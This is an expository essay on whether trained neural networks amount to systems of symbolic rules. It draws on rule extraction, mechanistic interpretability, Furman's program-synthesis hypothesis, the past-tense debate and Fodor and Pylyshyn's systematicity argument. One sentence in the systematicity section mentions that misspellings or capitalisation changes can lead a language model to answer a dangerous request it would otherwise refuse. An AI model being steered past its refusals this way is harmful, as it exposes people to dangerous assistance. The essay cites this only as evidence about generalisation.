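# Are trained neural networks systems of symbolic rules? What rule extraction and mechanistic interpretability can show

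## Rule systems, trained networks and three meanings of the question

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, come from a training procedure that adjusts them on example data. A large model has billions of weights. A rule system is an older kind of program in which people write statements of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", and a fixed procedure applies them.

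People have long asked whether that difference goes deeper than notation. Perhaps a trained network is a rule system written in a form we can't read, and enough work would recover the rules. Two lines of research bear on this. Rule extraction takes a trained network and produces a set of rules meant to describe what the network does. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a literature review, dates the start of this work to the late 1980s. Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain a network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. Both have produced results that look like rules, but the question of whether a network is a rule system has several meanings, and evidence for a yes in one sense is often not evidence for a yes in another.

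### How a rule system reaches a conclusion

Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, divide a rule system into the rules, a data base of facts and an interpreter that applies the rules to the facts. Take three rules about animals:

- If x has feathers, then x is a bird.
- If x is a bird, x cannot fly and x swims, then x is a penguin.
- If x is a penguin, then x eats fish.

Suppose the data base holds three facts about an animal named Olga: she has feathers, she cannot fly, and she swims. The interpreter searches the list for a rule whose conditions all match the facts and whose conclusion is not yet in the data base. Only the first rule qualifies, so the interpreter substitutes Olga for x and adds the fact that Olga is a bird. The second rule then matches, followed by the third, which adds the fact that Olga eats fish. Each step is an instance of modus ponens, the inference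 from "if P then Q" together with P to Q. Only the chain of rules connects having feathers with eating fish. Because x is a variable, the same three rules work for any animal, including animals unknown to whoever wrote the rules.

The interpreter matters as much as the rules, so a list of rules alone does not determine a computation. A different interpreter could start from the question of whether Olga eats fish, find the rule with that conclusion, and work backwards to its conditions. Davis and King give the example of a small grammar whose rules generate sentences when matched from one side and recognise them when matched from the other. The two systems behave quite differently. Rule systems can also use numbers, so numbers alone do not distinguish networks from them. MYCIN, a medical expert system, stored with each fact a value between −1 and 1 for how strongly the evidence confirmed it.

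### What is inside a network

The basic part of a network is a unit, or neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the products and a constant b to get z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. A common type, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, then outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a ReLU with two inputs, both weights equal to 1, and b = −1 outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the output is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the rule "if both conditions hold, fire" describes the unit exactly. But if the inputs are 0.9 and 0.8, the output is 0.7, a case the rule does not cover.

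A layer is a row of such units working on the same inputs, and a deep network stacks many layers, each feeding the next. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program runs the network on examples, expresses its error as a single number L, and calculates how L would change if each weight rose slightly. It then replaces each weight w with w − η · ∂L/∂w, a small step in the direction that lowers the error, where η sets the size of the step. Repeating this step many times is called gradient descent. The procedure contains no rule about the task, but nothing in it prevents the weights from coming to implement one.

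Current language models are mostly transformers, a type of network that works on a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

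Two kinds of component make these contributions. The first, the attention head, moves information between tokens. It computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each token it can draw on, multiplies the query with each key to get a score, and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. It then adds up the value vectors of those tokens in proportion to their shares. Elhage and colleagues show that which tokens a head copies from can be separated from what it copies, so researchers can study each on its own. The second component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, is a pair of ordinary layers that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. A transformer with no layers could base that score only on the current token, so at best it would amount to a table of which token tends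 to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Anything a transformer does beyond such a table must come from its heads and MLP blocks.

### Features, circuits and superposition

Finding rules in a network starts with finding something that could serve as a condition, such as "x has feathers". Researchers call the candidates features. These are properties of the input that the network represents, often as directions in the space of its activations (the values its units take on a given input). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require a feature both to predict that a concept is present and to change the behaviour connected with that concept when it is strengthened or suppressed. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out a particular task. The standard test for a feature or a circuit is a causal intervention, in which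 an experimenter changes an internal activation or connection and observes the effect on the output.

In language models, features rarely seem to have a unit to themselves, and many units respond to several unrelated things. To explain this, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) propose in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. They call this superposition. An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that if there are more features than neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out one neuron per feature.

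Elhage and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 on each of its neighbours and −0.81 on the two corners further off. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative constant can remove the 0.31. But if two features that are not neighbours occur together, the reading is 0.62 for the absent feature between them and only 0.19 for each of the two that are present. Storing all five therefore helps only when the features are sparse enough that such coincidences are rare.

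This is a problem for rule extraction, because a rule read off unit by unit would have conditions that mix unrelated properties. How far the toy result applies to large models is less settled. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalize to real networks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, treats the theory as useful in practice but concedes that it "still isn't that tested".

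### Three claims in one question

Someone who asserts that a trained network is a system of rules may mean any of the following.

1. Description: some set of rules describes the network's behaviour, at least over a certain range of inputs.
2. Equivalence: some rule system gives exactly the same output as the network on every possible input.
3. Use: the network computes its answers by applying those rules, so that identifiable parts of it do the work of the conditions, the conclusions and the procedure that chains them.

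An extracted description can match a network more or less closely, and the usual measure of this is fidelity. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) defines it as the percentage of test examples on which the extracted description and the network give the same answer. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which is the share of answers that are correct. If the network classifies a sick patient as healthy, a faithful set of rules must do so too. Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. When a network answers "no" to 95 of 100 test cases, the single rule "always answer no" has a fidelity of 95%, even though it leaves out what leads the network to answer differently in the other five.

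The other measure is comprehensibility, how easily a person can follow the description. Researchers usually measure it by counting the rules and the conditions per rule, but this is a proxy, since a short rule with obscure conditions may still be hard to follow. Improving one measure tends to worsen the other. *NN2Rules* (2022) presents a method that converts a network completely into a list of rules. For the networks it handles, the list has 100% fidelity by construction, so it is equivalent to the network. Keeping only part of the list makes it easier to read but loses some fidelity.

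Neither measure tests the claim about use, as an example from arithmetic shows. Imagine two programs that add whole numbers from 0 to 99. One looks up the answer in a table of all 10,000 sums. The other adds the units digits, carries a 1 if they come to ten or more, moves one column to the left and repeats. Someone who sees only questions and answers could test all 10,000 sums without finding a difference. The carrying rule describes both programs with 100% fidelity and is even equivalent to both on this range, although only the second program uses it.

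An investigator can tell the programs apart only by testing them beyond the original range or by examining their internal workings. Asked for 127 + 35, the second program answers 162, while the table has no entry. Deleting the carrying step makes 6,975 of the 10,000 answers wrong (27 + 35 now gives 52), whereas overwriting one entry in the table changes only one answer. In work on rule extraction, *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls the agreement of predictions external fidelity and distinguishes it from internal fidelity, which concerns how the model arrives at them. It describes internal fidelity as notably hard to assess.

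Philosophers found the same gap in the study of language. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two English grammars that define the same infinite set of sentences. In Denmark, the boys of one school learn English from the first grammar and the boys of another school learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, but each guides only half of them. For Quine, a rule fits behaviour if it describes the behaviour truly, and guides behaviour if it helps cause it. A falling stone fits the law of falling bodies but is not guided by it, because being guided by a rule in his sense requires knowing the rule and being able to state it.

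That last condition is stricter than claim 3 requires, since an adding program can carry digits without being able to report that it does. The claim about use is closer to the position Quine ascribed to the linguist Noam Chomsky, that native speakers follow one grammar rather than its equivalent rival without being able to say so. Quine did not reject this position outright, but he asked what evidence could favour one of two grammars that agree on every sentence. He suggested that speakers' readiness to accept certain transformations or inferences might provide some. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered the criticism, but disputes that consensus.

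Investigators can intervene on a network's mechanism and see which answers change, an option Quine did not consider for speakers. This makes claim 3 testable in a way that claims about unconscious grammar were not in 1970. However, Saul Kripke later argued that no fact about a person settles which rule they follow, which suggests that some doubt may survive any such test.

If rules describe the behavior of a person or a trained network well, that is a reason to look for a mechanism that uses those rules, but it does not prove that one exists. Davis and King quote the psychologists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who argued in 1972 that rule systems model human problem-solving so well because a system of that kind produces it. Newell and Simon admitted that they could not yet prove this, and Davis and King left the matter open.

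People who compare networks with rule systems tend towards one of three views. The first is that training is a way of writing programs. In *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, Petricek (2020) accepts this comparison for how programs run, but not for how people construct, understand or verify them. The second is that networks work without rules, because they use learned vectors of activity in place of hand-designed rules operating on symbols, a contrast Bengio, LeCun and Hinton draw in *Deep Learning for AI*. The third is that the contrast between networks and rule systems was overdrawn from the start, because an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact network, as Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*.

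## The view that training writes programs

The simplest argument that training writes rules requires no evidence from inside a network. A computer runs a trained network as a sequence of instructions: multiply these two numbers, add a third, replace the result with zero if it is negative. The last instruction has the form of an if-then rule. The same input produces the same scores every time, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. (Chatbots vary their answers because the surrounding software draws each token at random, with odds that depend on the scores.) On this view, a network is therefore a program like any other, except that training wrote it instead of a programmer.

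Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, popularised a version of this idea in his essay "Software 2.0" (2017). He treated a network's weights as code that no person writes by hand. People choose the training data and the network's design, and the training procedure sets the weights. In a mathematical note, *Spaces of programs and synthesis*, dmurfet (2018) credited deep learning with starting "a broad re-examination of the practice of computer programming".

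### Which rules training could have written

A network does run on instructions, but people wrote them: the code that multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero. The code is the same before training, when the weights are random and the network can do nothing useful. Training changes only the numbers. For example, the ReLU unit from the previous section outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), so it fires only when both conditions hold. If training moves the constant from −1 to 0, the unit fires when at least one of them holds. This changes the rule about the task from "and" to "or" without changing the arithmetic operations.

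Every network of a given design therefore follows the same rules of arithmetic, whatever it has learned. The question of whether a network is a rule system is about rules for the task, such as "if x has feathers, then x is a bird".

Knowing that a network is a program doesn't tell us whether it has learned rules. In a 2017 experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs with their real labels, then trained the same design on photographs with random labels. Both networks learned nearly all their training examples, but only the first did well on new images. Both are deterministic programs that run the same instructions, but the second cannot have learned a rule that links images to labels, because its labels were random.

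A defender can answer that the weights are the program and the arithmetic runs it. In Davis and King's terms, the arithmetic would be the interpreter and the weights would replace the rule list. An ordinary processor also repeats a fixed cycle on the numbers in its memory, and those numbers can still be a program. This reply is fair, but it shows only that weights could encode rules about a task. We need evidence to tell whether a particular set of weights does.

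### Learning as a search for short programs

In *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), Zach Furman hypothesizes that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple algorithms, composed of parts, that explain the training data. He describes this idea as common among researchers at leading AI companies but rarely written down. He sets aside the deflationary argument because it is trivial that a computer can execute a network. He compares a network to an FPGA, a chip with a generic grid of logic components that an engineer configures into a specific circuit. The network's design corresponds to the grid, and its weights correspond to the configuration. On his hypothesis, training finds a configuration that amounts to a program for the task.

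The ideal behind this view is Solomonoff induction, a theory of learning that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. Every program that reproduces the data so far is a hypothesis, and a program of ℓ bits gets a starting weight of 2^−ℓ. The learner combines the programs' predictions according to their weights. Suppose the data are 2, 4, 6, 8. One program prints the even numbers, while another prints those four numbers followed by 11. If the first takes 20 bits and the second 40, the first has about a million (2²⁰) times the weight, so the learner expects 10.

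Furman warns that some proofs that this method is optimal are circular, because they assume that the data come from a short program. A better result makes no such assumption. It shows that on any sequence, the method's total error exceeds that of any computable rival by at most a constant that depends on the rival's complexity. However, no computer can carry out the method, because that would require determining which programs ever finish, which no procedure can do in general. Even approximating the method takes exponential time.

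Gradient descent, by contrast, uses only the local slope of the error at each step and never lists programs. Furman conjectures that it nevertheless ends up with something like a program. He cites as direct evidence networks whose parts researchers have traced, including a small one that learned to add numbers on a clock face using trigonometry. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, a neuron that detects cars takes its input from detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which draw on detectors for simpler shapes. Many later detectors share the same edge detectors, much as many parts of a program call the same subroutine.

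He also argues from the size of networks that the functions they learn must be unusual. A 1989 theorem by DeVore, Howard and Micchelli implies that approximating arbitrary smooth functions of d inputs to within an error ε takes at least on the order of ε^(−d/r) parameters, where r measures smoothness. With ε = 0.1 and r = 2, that is about 10⁵ parameters for 10 inputs and 10⁵⁰ for 100. Yet networks classify photographs, which can have a million pixels, with a tiny fraction of the parameters this formula gives. Functions with short programs could be the unusual functions, since a network can represent any reasonably small circuit of logic gates with a reasonably small number of neurons. Deep networks can also represent certain step-by-step functions that would take a shallow network exponentially more parameters.

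The random-label experiment also fits the hypothesis. A short program can map real photographs to their labels, but no program for random labels is shorter than a table listing them.

This indirect evidence seems weaker than the evidence from traced circuits. The parameter count shows that real tasks have some structure, but Furman concedes that the structure need not be composition. Even if a task has a short program, a network might do well by approximating the program's results on typical inputs without carrying out its steps.

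### What would count as finding a program

Furman defines a program as a solution that composes simple pieces, each of which works on only a few inputs. Without that limit, a piece that took the whole problem as input could be a table of answers. The pieces must be distinct, though the values may be continuous. He also insists that two networks can compute the same function and still contain different programs, as with the table of sums and the carrying procedure in the previous section. His hypothesis is therefore a claim about use, the strongest of the three claims in that section.

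However, his notion of a program covers more than rule systems. Adding by trigonometry counts as a program, though it contains no statement like "if x is a bird". A network could therefore confirm the hypothesis without being a system of symbolic rules.

The definition is also too loose to separate an algorithm from a lookup table. An engineer can build the table of 10,000 sums from two-input logic gates, and all of a network's arithmetic breaks down into operations on two numbers. The carrying procedure is an algorithm because it reuses the same pieces for every column and so needs far fewer of them. Furman agrees that reuse makes a program compact, but he has no way yet to measure how compact the program inside a given set of weights is.

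He takes the evidence to show that networks can learn solutions of this kind, and that these solutions sometimes appear together with success on new inputs. He says explicitly that it does not show that this always happens or that training consistently favours simplicity, and that it does not explain how gradient descent would find such programs efficiently. He regards clean, complete interpretability results as very rare.

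Furman argues that networks can run programs even though most of them look messy inside. He cites a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the processor of an old games machine. They recorded from single transistors and disabled them to see which games stopped working. These methods did not reveal how the processor worked, although it was running programs. Disorder at the level of transistors or neurons is therefore compatible with order at another level, but the study gives no positive reason to expect order in a particular network. If researchers could explain every failed search for order by saying they had looked at the wrong level, no result could count against the hypothesis.

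A formal version of this view would help, but Furman describes two obstacles to one. Programs are discrete, whereas weights vary continuously. If one set of weights implements a program with an extra subroutine and another implements it without, the network's behaviour changes gradually along a continuous path between them, and there is no natural point at which to say that the subroutine has gone. So the theory needs to explain when two settings of the weights implement the same program.

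He suggests studying degeneracies, directions in which the weights can move without changing the output for any input, at least to a first approximation. The simplest case is a unit that never fires. Its outgoing weights make no difference, so the network behaves like a smaller one. From that point, training could add or remove a component without abruptly changing the output. Singular learning theory, which applies algebraic geometry to learning, studies how such degeneracies shape training.

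The other obstacle is the search. The error L usually contains no term for program length, so something else would have to make gradient descent prefer short programs. Training the clock-arithmetic network included one known pressure of this kind, a penalty on large weights. Furman doubts that this explains learning in general. He speculates instead that the way weights map onto functions places programs with shared structure close together, so that training can build complicated programs out of simpler ones. Until someone makes this precise, researchers can test the hypothesis only one network at a time.

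### Whether the hypothesis is trivial, and whether "synthesis" is the right word

A commenter with a doctorate from a program-synthesis laboratory objected that the essay had little content. The commenter argued that programs are functions, that learning fits functions to data, and that people in genetic programming (which breeds programs by mutation and selection) have long described learning programs as generalised curve-fitting. On this reading, the essay's only point is that a program can be seen as a complicated curve.

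Furman answered that the objection confuses his claim with the almost trivially true one that searching for programs is one way of searching for functions. He was claiming that deep learning looks like generic function fitting but behaves like a search for simple programs. Fitting a polynomial to data is also function fitting, but nobody thinks it finds programs in any interesting sense. He said deep learning differs because networks can express nearly any efficient computation and their training favours simple solutions.

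The distinction answers the objection that the view is trivial, but the range of functions networks can express is not enough to support the claim, since polynomials of high enough degree can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. The difference must lie in how compactly networks represent programs and in a bias toward simple ones. Furman says the evidence has not established a consistent bias of this kind.

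The critic then reread the essay with "Solomonoff induction" in place of "program synthesis" and now found the thesis close to obvious, because the critic could not see what networks would be doing other than searching for fairly simple solutions with shared parts. But the critic expected the networks to be less tidy than the ideal. They would be about as modular as living organisms, with strange couplings and fragile spots, and their solutions would be simple but not the simplest possible.

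They also disagreed about the word "synthesis". The critic pointed out that for some sixty years it has been a technical term for practical methods that generate programs from specifications or examples, and recommended "program induction" instead. Furman had avoided "induction" because it suggests predicting sequences, and because he thinks gradient descent constructs a program step by step, whereas Solomonoff's method goes through all possible programs. The critic replied that going through all possible programs is a standard synthesis technique, and the first one taught in a well-known course.

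Published usage of "synthesis" supports the critic. *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) reserves the term for methods that return an explicit program and uses "induction" for models that learn to mimic one, which it compares to image classifiers. A more recent survey, *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025), applies "synthesis" to learned functions that take the form of programs with symbolic primitives, often alongside neural components. In both uses, a person can read at least part of the method's output. Ordinary training produces weights, so calling it synthesis can suggest that someone already has the program.

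### Whether people could have written the program directly

If training writes programs, perhaps people could write the same programs themselves and do without the network. Members of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, debated this in the comments on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), an essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. The essay argued against hoping to replace neural networks with something more readable. 1a3orn argued that any system that predicts text as well as GPT-4 would be hard to interpret at first, because its representations would have to cover everything people write about.

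One commenter thought this position nearly contradicted itself, because the essay also celebrated the successes of interpretability. If researchers work out that a group of neurons detects curves, they can replace those neurons with ordinary code that performs the same function. The network will behave as before if they have understood the neurons correctly. Doing this for every part would make the whole network "basically GOFAI", in the commenter's words, meaning good old-fashioned AI, the tradition of hand-written symbolic programs. And if such a program is possible, it makes sense to wish that people had developed it directly.

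Someone else in the discussion imagined a version of ChatGPT written in readable Python, with a chess engine for chess, a rhyme checker for poems and a long list of facts. Changing the entry "penguins live in Antarctica" to "penguins live in Canada" would make penguins start to appear in its poems about Canada.

According to a reply defending *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, even if a trained network could be fully translated into a program, it would not follow that anyone could find that program without a network. An algorithm may have an exact equivalent in another form that is too hard to find by searching in that form. The reply's example was the decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Any ReLU network seems to have an equivalent tree, perhaps an enormous one, but for many tasks a method that searches for trees would not find it in any practical amount of time.

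Another commenter thought decision trees were too crude to represent everything people can write by hand. A blind search for trees would never have produced a good chess evaluator either, but programmers wrote evaluators by hand that were essentially decision trees, and these worked reasonably well until neural networks replaced them. On this view, direct design is slower than training, but not astronomically slower.

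The commenter who raised the contradiction added that interpretation aims to recover the algorithm that gradient descent found, not just any equivalent one. Gradient descent finds it blindly within a single training run, so a designer who understood the subject should need fewer computational steps to find it.

That last inference is doubtful. A training run shows how much computation is enough to find the algorithm by adjusting weights, where the effect of each small change can be used to choose the next one. Program code can't be searched this way, because changing one symbol usually breaks the program. Even if interpretability recovers the program, direct design is feasible only if the program is small enough for people to devise and they understand the task well enough to write it without a trained network to copy. Chess programmers could draw on centuries of theory, but people have much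 less to draw on for recognising a face or continuing an arbitrary paragraph.

The opposing side must assume that human insight cannot close the gap between translating a program and discovering it. Decision trees don't establish this, because nobody proposes to build AI out of them alone. The history of vision, speech and translation is better support, since learned systems overtook decades of hand-built ones within a few years. But that history doesn't settle what people could have written with more time, because they were competing with a method that produced results sooner. A failure of direct design would not count against Furman's hypothesis either, since a network could contain a program that nobody would have found any other way.

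## The view that networks work without rules

Furman hypothesizes that training finds something like a program. According to an older, rival view, a network can behave as if it followed rules it does not contain. Rumelhart and McClelland illustrate this with a honeycomb in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986). A rule describes the regular pattern of the cells, but on their account the pattern forms because balls of wax press against each other, without the rule being stated anywhere in the process.

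English speakers add -ed to new verbs and pronounce it correctly, though few could say what determines the pronunciation. A common explanation of such grammatical knowledge is that the mind stores the rule as a statement that its language mechanisms can consult but speakers cannot put into words. Rumelhart and McClelland rejected this explanation. They agreed that rules describe what speakers do, at least roughly, but thought that connections between simple units could produce the same behaviour without any such statement.

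They chose the past tense because children seem to acquire a rule for it. At first, children correctly use a few common verbs, mostly irregular ones such as "came" and "went". Later they start to say "comed" or "camed", and if an adult teaches them the invented verb "rick", they say "ricked". They come to use the correct irregular forms only gradually, over several years. In the middle stage, it looks as if children have discovered a rule and are overusing it.

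### A network that learned the past tense

The part of the network that learns has two pools of units, one for the sound of a verb's root and one for the sound of its past tense. Because the pools have a fixed size and words vary in length, Rumelhart and McClelland represented each word by its overlapping groups of three sounds, called Wickelphones, with # marking the word's edges. If letters stand for sounds, "pat" becomes #pa, pat and at#, while "patted" becomes #pa, pat, ati, tid and id#. To save units and let similar words share them, the encoding breaks each Wickelphone into triples of phonetic features. For example, one triple for ipt is a vowel, then an unvoiced sound, then a stop.

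Every input unit connects to every output unit, and all the weights start at zero. Given a root, each output unit adds up the weights from the active input units and subtracts its own threshold to get x. The unit then switches on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x/T)), where T sets how random the response is. With T = 1, the unit switches on half the time if x is 0 and about 88% of the time if x is 2.

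The training program compares each output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit is off and should be on, the program raises the weights from the active inputs by a small fixed amount and lowers the threshold by the same amount. If the unit is on and should be off, the program does the reverse, and if the unit is right, the program changes nothing. This procedure is simple and related to gradient descent.

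The past tenses of "walk", "talk" and "look" all end in a t sound. Training on each of these verbs strengthens connections from features of the root to features of that ending. A new verb that shares those root features will tend to activate the ending too, although no unit stands for the rule "add -ed". Training on regular verbs can also make the network tend to produce "comed" for an irregular verb such as "come", until training on "came" corrects the weights.

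Rumelhart and McClelland used 506 verbs, 98 of them irregular. According to Pinker and Prince's *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), the network handled both regular and irregular verbs and produced past tenses for verbs outside its training set. It also distinguished the endings of "walked", "jogged" and "sweated", went through stages like those of children, and made errors such as "ated" and "wented". Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child learning the past tense need not work out what the rules are, "nor even that there are rules".

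The absence of a written rule is not enough to support this conclusion. Pinker and Prince point out that rules are also hard to find in the circuit diagram of a computer that proves theorems, even though that computer manipulates symbols by rule. The adding program that carries digits would still use the carrying procedure if an engineer built it directly into circuits. To show that a network works without a rule, one has to show that its parts do not function as the rule's conditions and conclusion.

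### What Pinker and Prince objected to

Pinker and Prince praised the model for being explicit enough to test, then argued that it failed. One problem was how it encoded words. In the Australian language Oykangand, "algal" (straight) and "algalgal" (ramrod straight) consist of the same Wickelphones, so the network represents them identically. By contrast, "slit" and "silt" share no Wickelphones, though they differ only in the order of two sounds.

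The model also performed poorly. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, report Pinker and Prince's estimate that its output best matched the correct past tense for only about 67% of verbs. The model was awkward to score because it output a set of features, not a word. For each test verb, Rumelhart and McClelland picked plausible answers by hand, such as "broke" and "braked" for "break", and took the one closest to the output. Some of the model's errors were unlike those people make. It turned "ping" into "pang", for example, whereas children rarely treat a regular verb as irregular.

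The past-tense network resembled children's development partly because its training data began with mostly irregular verbs and then added many regular ones. Pinker and Prince cited evidence that the proportion of regular verbs in what children hear stays constant while they are learning. They also objected that the network could learn rules that no human language has, such as reversing every word, so that "brag" becomes "garb".

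Their own proposal combined a rule for regular verbs with a memory for irregular ones. They thought many of the model's failures came from its basis in connectionism, the approach that explains thought by networks of simple units, and they inferred that psychology could not do without rules.

They also explained what it would mean for a network to replace a rule system. In that case, nobody could match the network's parts to the steps of the symbolic theory, or its internal states to the theory's intermediate results. Damage to the network would not remove one rule and leave the others intact. The symbolic theory might still predict behaviour approximately, but it would not literally describe the process at any level. They called this position eliminative connectionism and contrasted it with the relation between software and hardware, where the same machine can be described exactly in terms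 of either its program or its circuits. Interventions on a network could therefore help to settle the dispute, although the past-tense debate mostly compared outputs.

### The same task with a modern network

Kirov and Cotterell returned to the task with an encoder–decoder, a design from machine translation. One part of the network takes in the verb sound by sound, and the other produces the past tense sound by sound, using the input as needed. This design doesn't need Wickelphones, so words of any length get distinct representations. They trained it on 80% of a set of 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and kept 10% for the final test. For comparison, they used the same data to train Albright and Hayes's Minimal Generalization Learner, a program that learns explicit rules.

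| Correct past tenses | Rule learner | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Regular verbs seen in training | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Irregular verbs seen in training | 0% | 97.6% |
| New regular verbs | 100% | 98.9% |
| New irregular verbs | 0% | 28.6% |
| All new verbs | 94.5% | 95.1% |

The rule learner never preferred an irregular form, even for verbs in its training set. The network learned nearly all the irregular verbs in its training set and still treated most new verbs as regular, as people do. It also got some new irregular verbs right, such as "withdraw", which contains a verb it had learned, and "sling", which resembles "fling" and "cling". Across all new verbs, the network led the rule learner by 0.6 percentage points, or two or three verbs.

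Kirov and Cotterell's network made none of the "ated" errors of the 1986 network, and its only mistakes on irregular verbs were regularisations such as "throwed". They say that the old problems are gone, but one of the network's few errors on regular verbs was "thun" as the past tense of "thin". This resembles "spun" from "spin", so it is the same kind of mistake as "pang".

Pinker and Prince had also complained that a network for one verb form could not exploit sound patterns that several forms share. For example, the -s of "walks" changes its pronunciation after certain sounds, much as -ed does. Kirov and Cotterell trained a network on four verb forms at once. It learned the past tense faster than the network trained on that form alone, though its final accuracy was not significantly different.

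The comparison with people is less secure. On 74 invented verbs such as "rife", the network's probabilities matched how often people said "rifed" or "rofe" somewhat better than the rule learner's scores did. The correlations were 0.48 and 0.45 for the network and 0.35 and 0.36 for the rule learner. The network's figures come from a single trained model, and another random start might give different ones. The network also didn't show the overall decline and recovery in accuracy on irregular verbs that researchers report in children, although individual verbs switched back and forth between right and wrong forms during training.

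These results weaken the argument that networks cannot learn the past tense, but they don't show that the successful network works without rules. Kirov and Cotterell set that question aside and say that any system that picks up predictable patterns may count as rule-governed. They also could not tell whether their network had separate paths for regular and irregular verbs. In one respect, their network's success makes the eliminative position harder to defend. The 1986 network had a single layer of adjustable weights, which left little room for a hidden procedure. The newer network has several layers and carries information from one sound to the next, so it could implement a rule that nobody has looked for.

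Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut thought it was "not clear who 'won' the debate". They were more confident that it had moved the study of language away from abstract descriptions of what speakers know and towards the statistics of what they hear.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a more general objection in 1988, one that did not depend on how well any particular network performed. It concerns systematicity, the property that whoever can handle one combination of parts can handle their other combinations. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, give the example that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". The argument runs roughly as follows:

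1. Human thought is systematic, and a theory of the mind must explain why.
2. A classical symbol system explains it. The system builds both sentences from the same symbols and applies the same rules to them, so it cannot handle one without being able to handle the other.
3. A network either implements such a system or it does not.
4. If it does not, nothing in its design rules out a network that understands one sentence and not the other, so it fails to explain systematicity.
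5. If it does, the symbol system provides the explanation, and the network is only the hardware it runs on.
6. Either way, networks offer no alternative to the classical theory.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the option in step 5 made networks uninteresting as a theory of the mind. If that option were correct, though, trained networks would be rule systems. They would reach their conclusions by applying rules to symbols, which is the claim about use. And if networks had no other way to be systematic, systematic behaviour alone would establish that claim.

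That inference is too quick, because a complete table of sums handles 27 + 35 and 35 + 27 equally well without applying any rule of addition. Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that the table does not explain why it handles both, since someone could as easily have left out one of the two entries. But for a trained network, the training text might provide the explanation. People who write about dogs chasing cats also write about cats chasing dogs, and training on such text could produce the ability to handle both kinds of sentence.

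Griffiths and colleagues note that training on perfectly systematic data has often failed to produce systematic generalisation. They report better results with meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems and so gets better at combining familiar parts in new ways. If they are right, systematicity can depend on training as well as design, a possibility that step 4 leaves out.

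Critics have commonly replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument in two ways. Some said that suitable networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed, while others said that people are less so. Large language models have strengthened the first reply. They can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination they are unlikely to have met in training. Yet they can also behave unsystematically. A misspelling or a change of capital letters can make a model answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse. Tests designed for the purpose are needed to determine whether such failures show that networks lack variables, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued.

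### Smolensky's position between the two

Paul Smolensky's "On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism", also from 1988, takes a position between the view that networks implement symbol systems exactly and the view that they have no symbols at all. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, call this position limitivism. It holds that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but in practice realise them only approximately. Symbols help to explain what a network does, but an exact account has to refer to its units and weights. Exceptions to a symbolic rule would then come from the same process as the cases that fit it.

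This differs from saying that software approximately describes a computer. A working program predicts every step of the computation at its own level, whereas Smolensky expects symbolic descriptions of networks to be wrong in some cases even when the network works normally. His claim also leaves open which limit is relevant. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, mention more training, larger networks, higher numerical precision and less noise as candidates.

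They tested the idea on several networks, including the language model GPT-OSS-20b. They proposed that a sentence's representation is approximately a sum of vectors, each combining a word with its position. If this is right, the representation of "The spy helped the clever poet" can be edited by subtracting the vector for "clever" as a description of the object and adding the one for "clever" as a description of the subject. The model should then respond as though the spy were clever. Across 31 types of edit to arithmetic, logic, code and language, the model responded as predicted 90.3% of the time on average.

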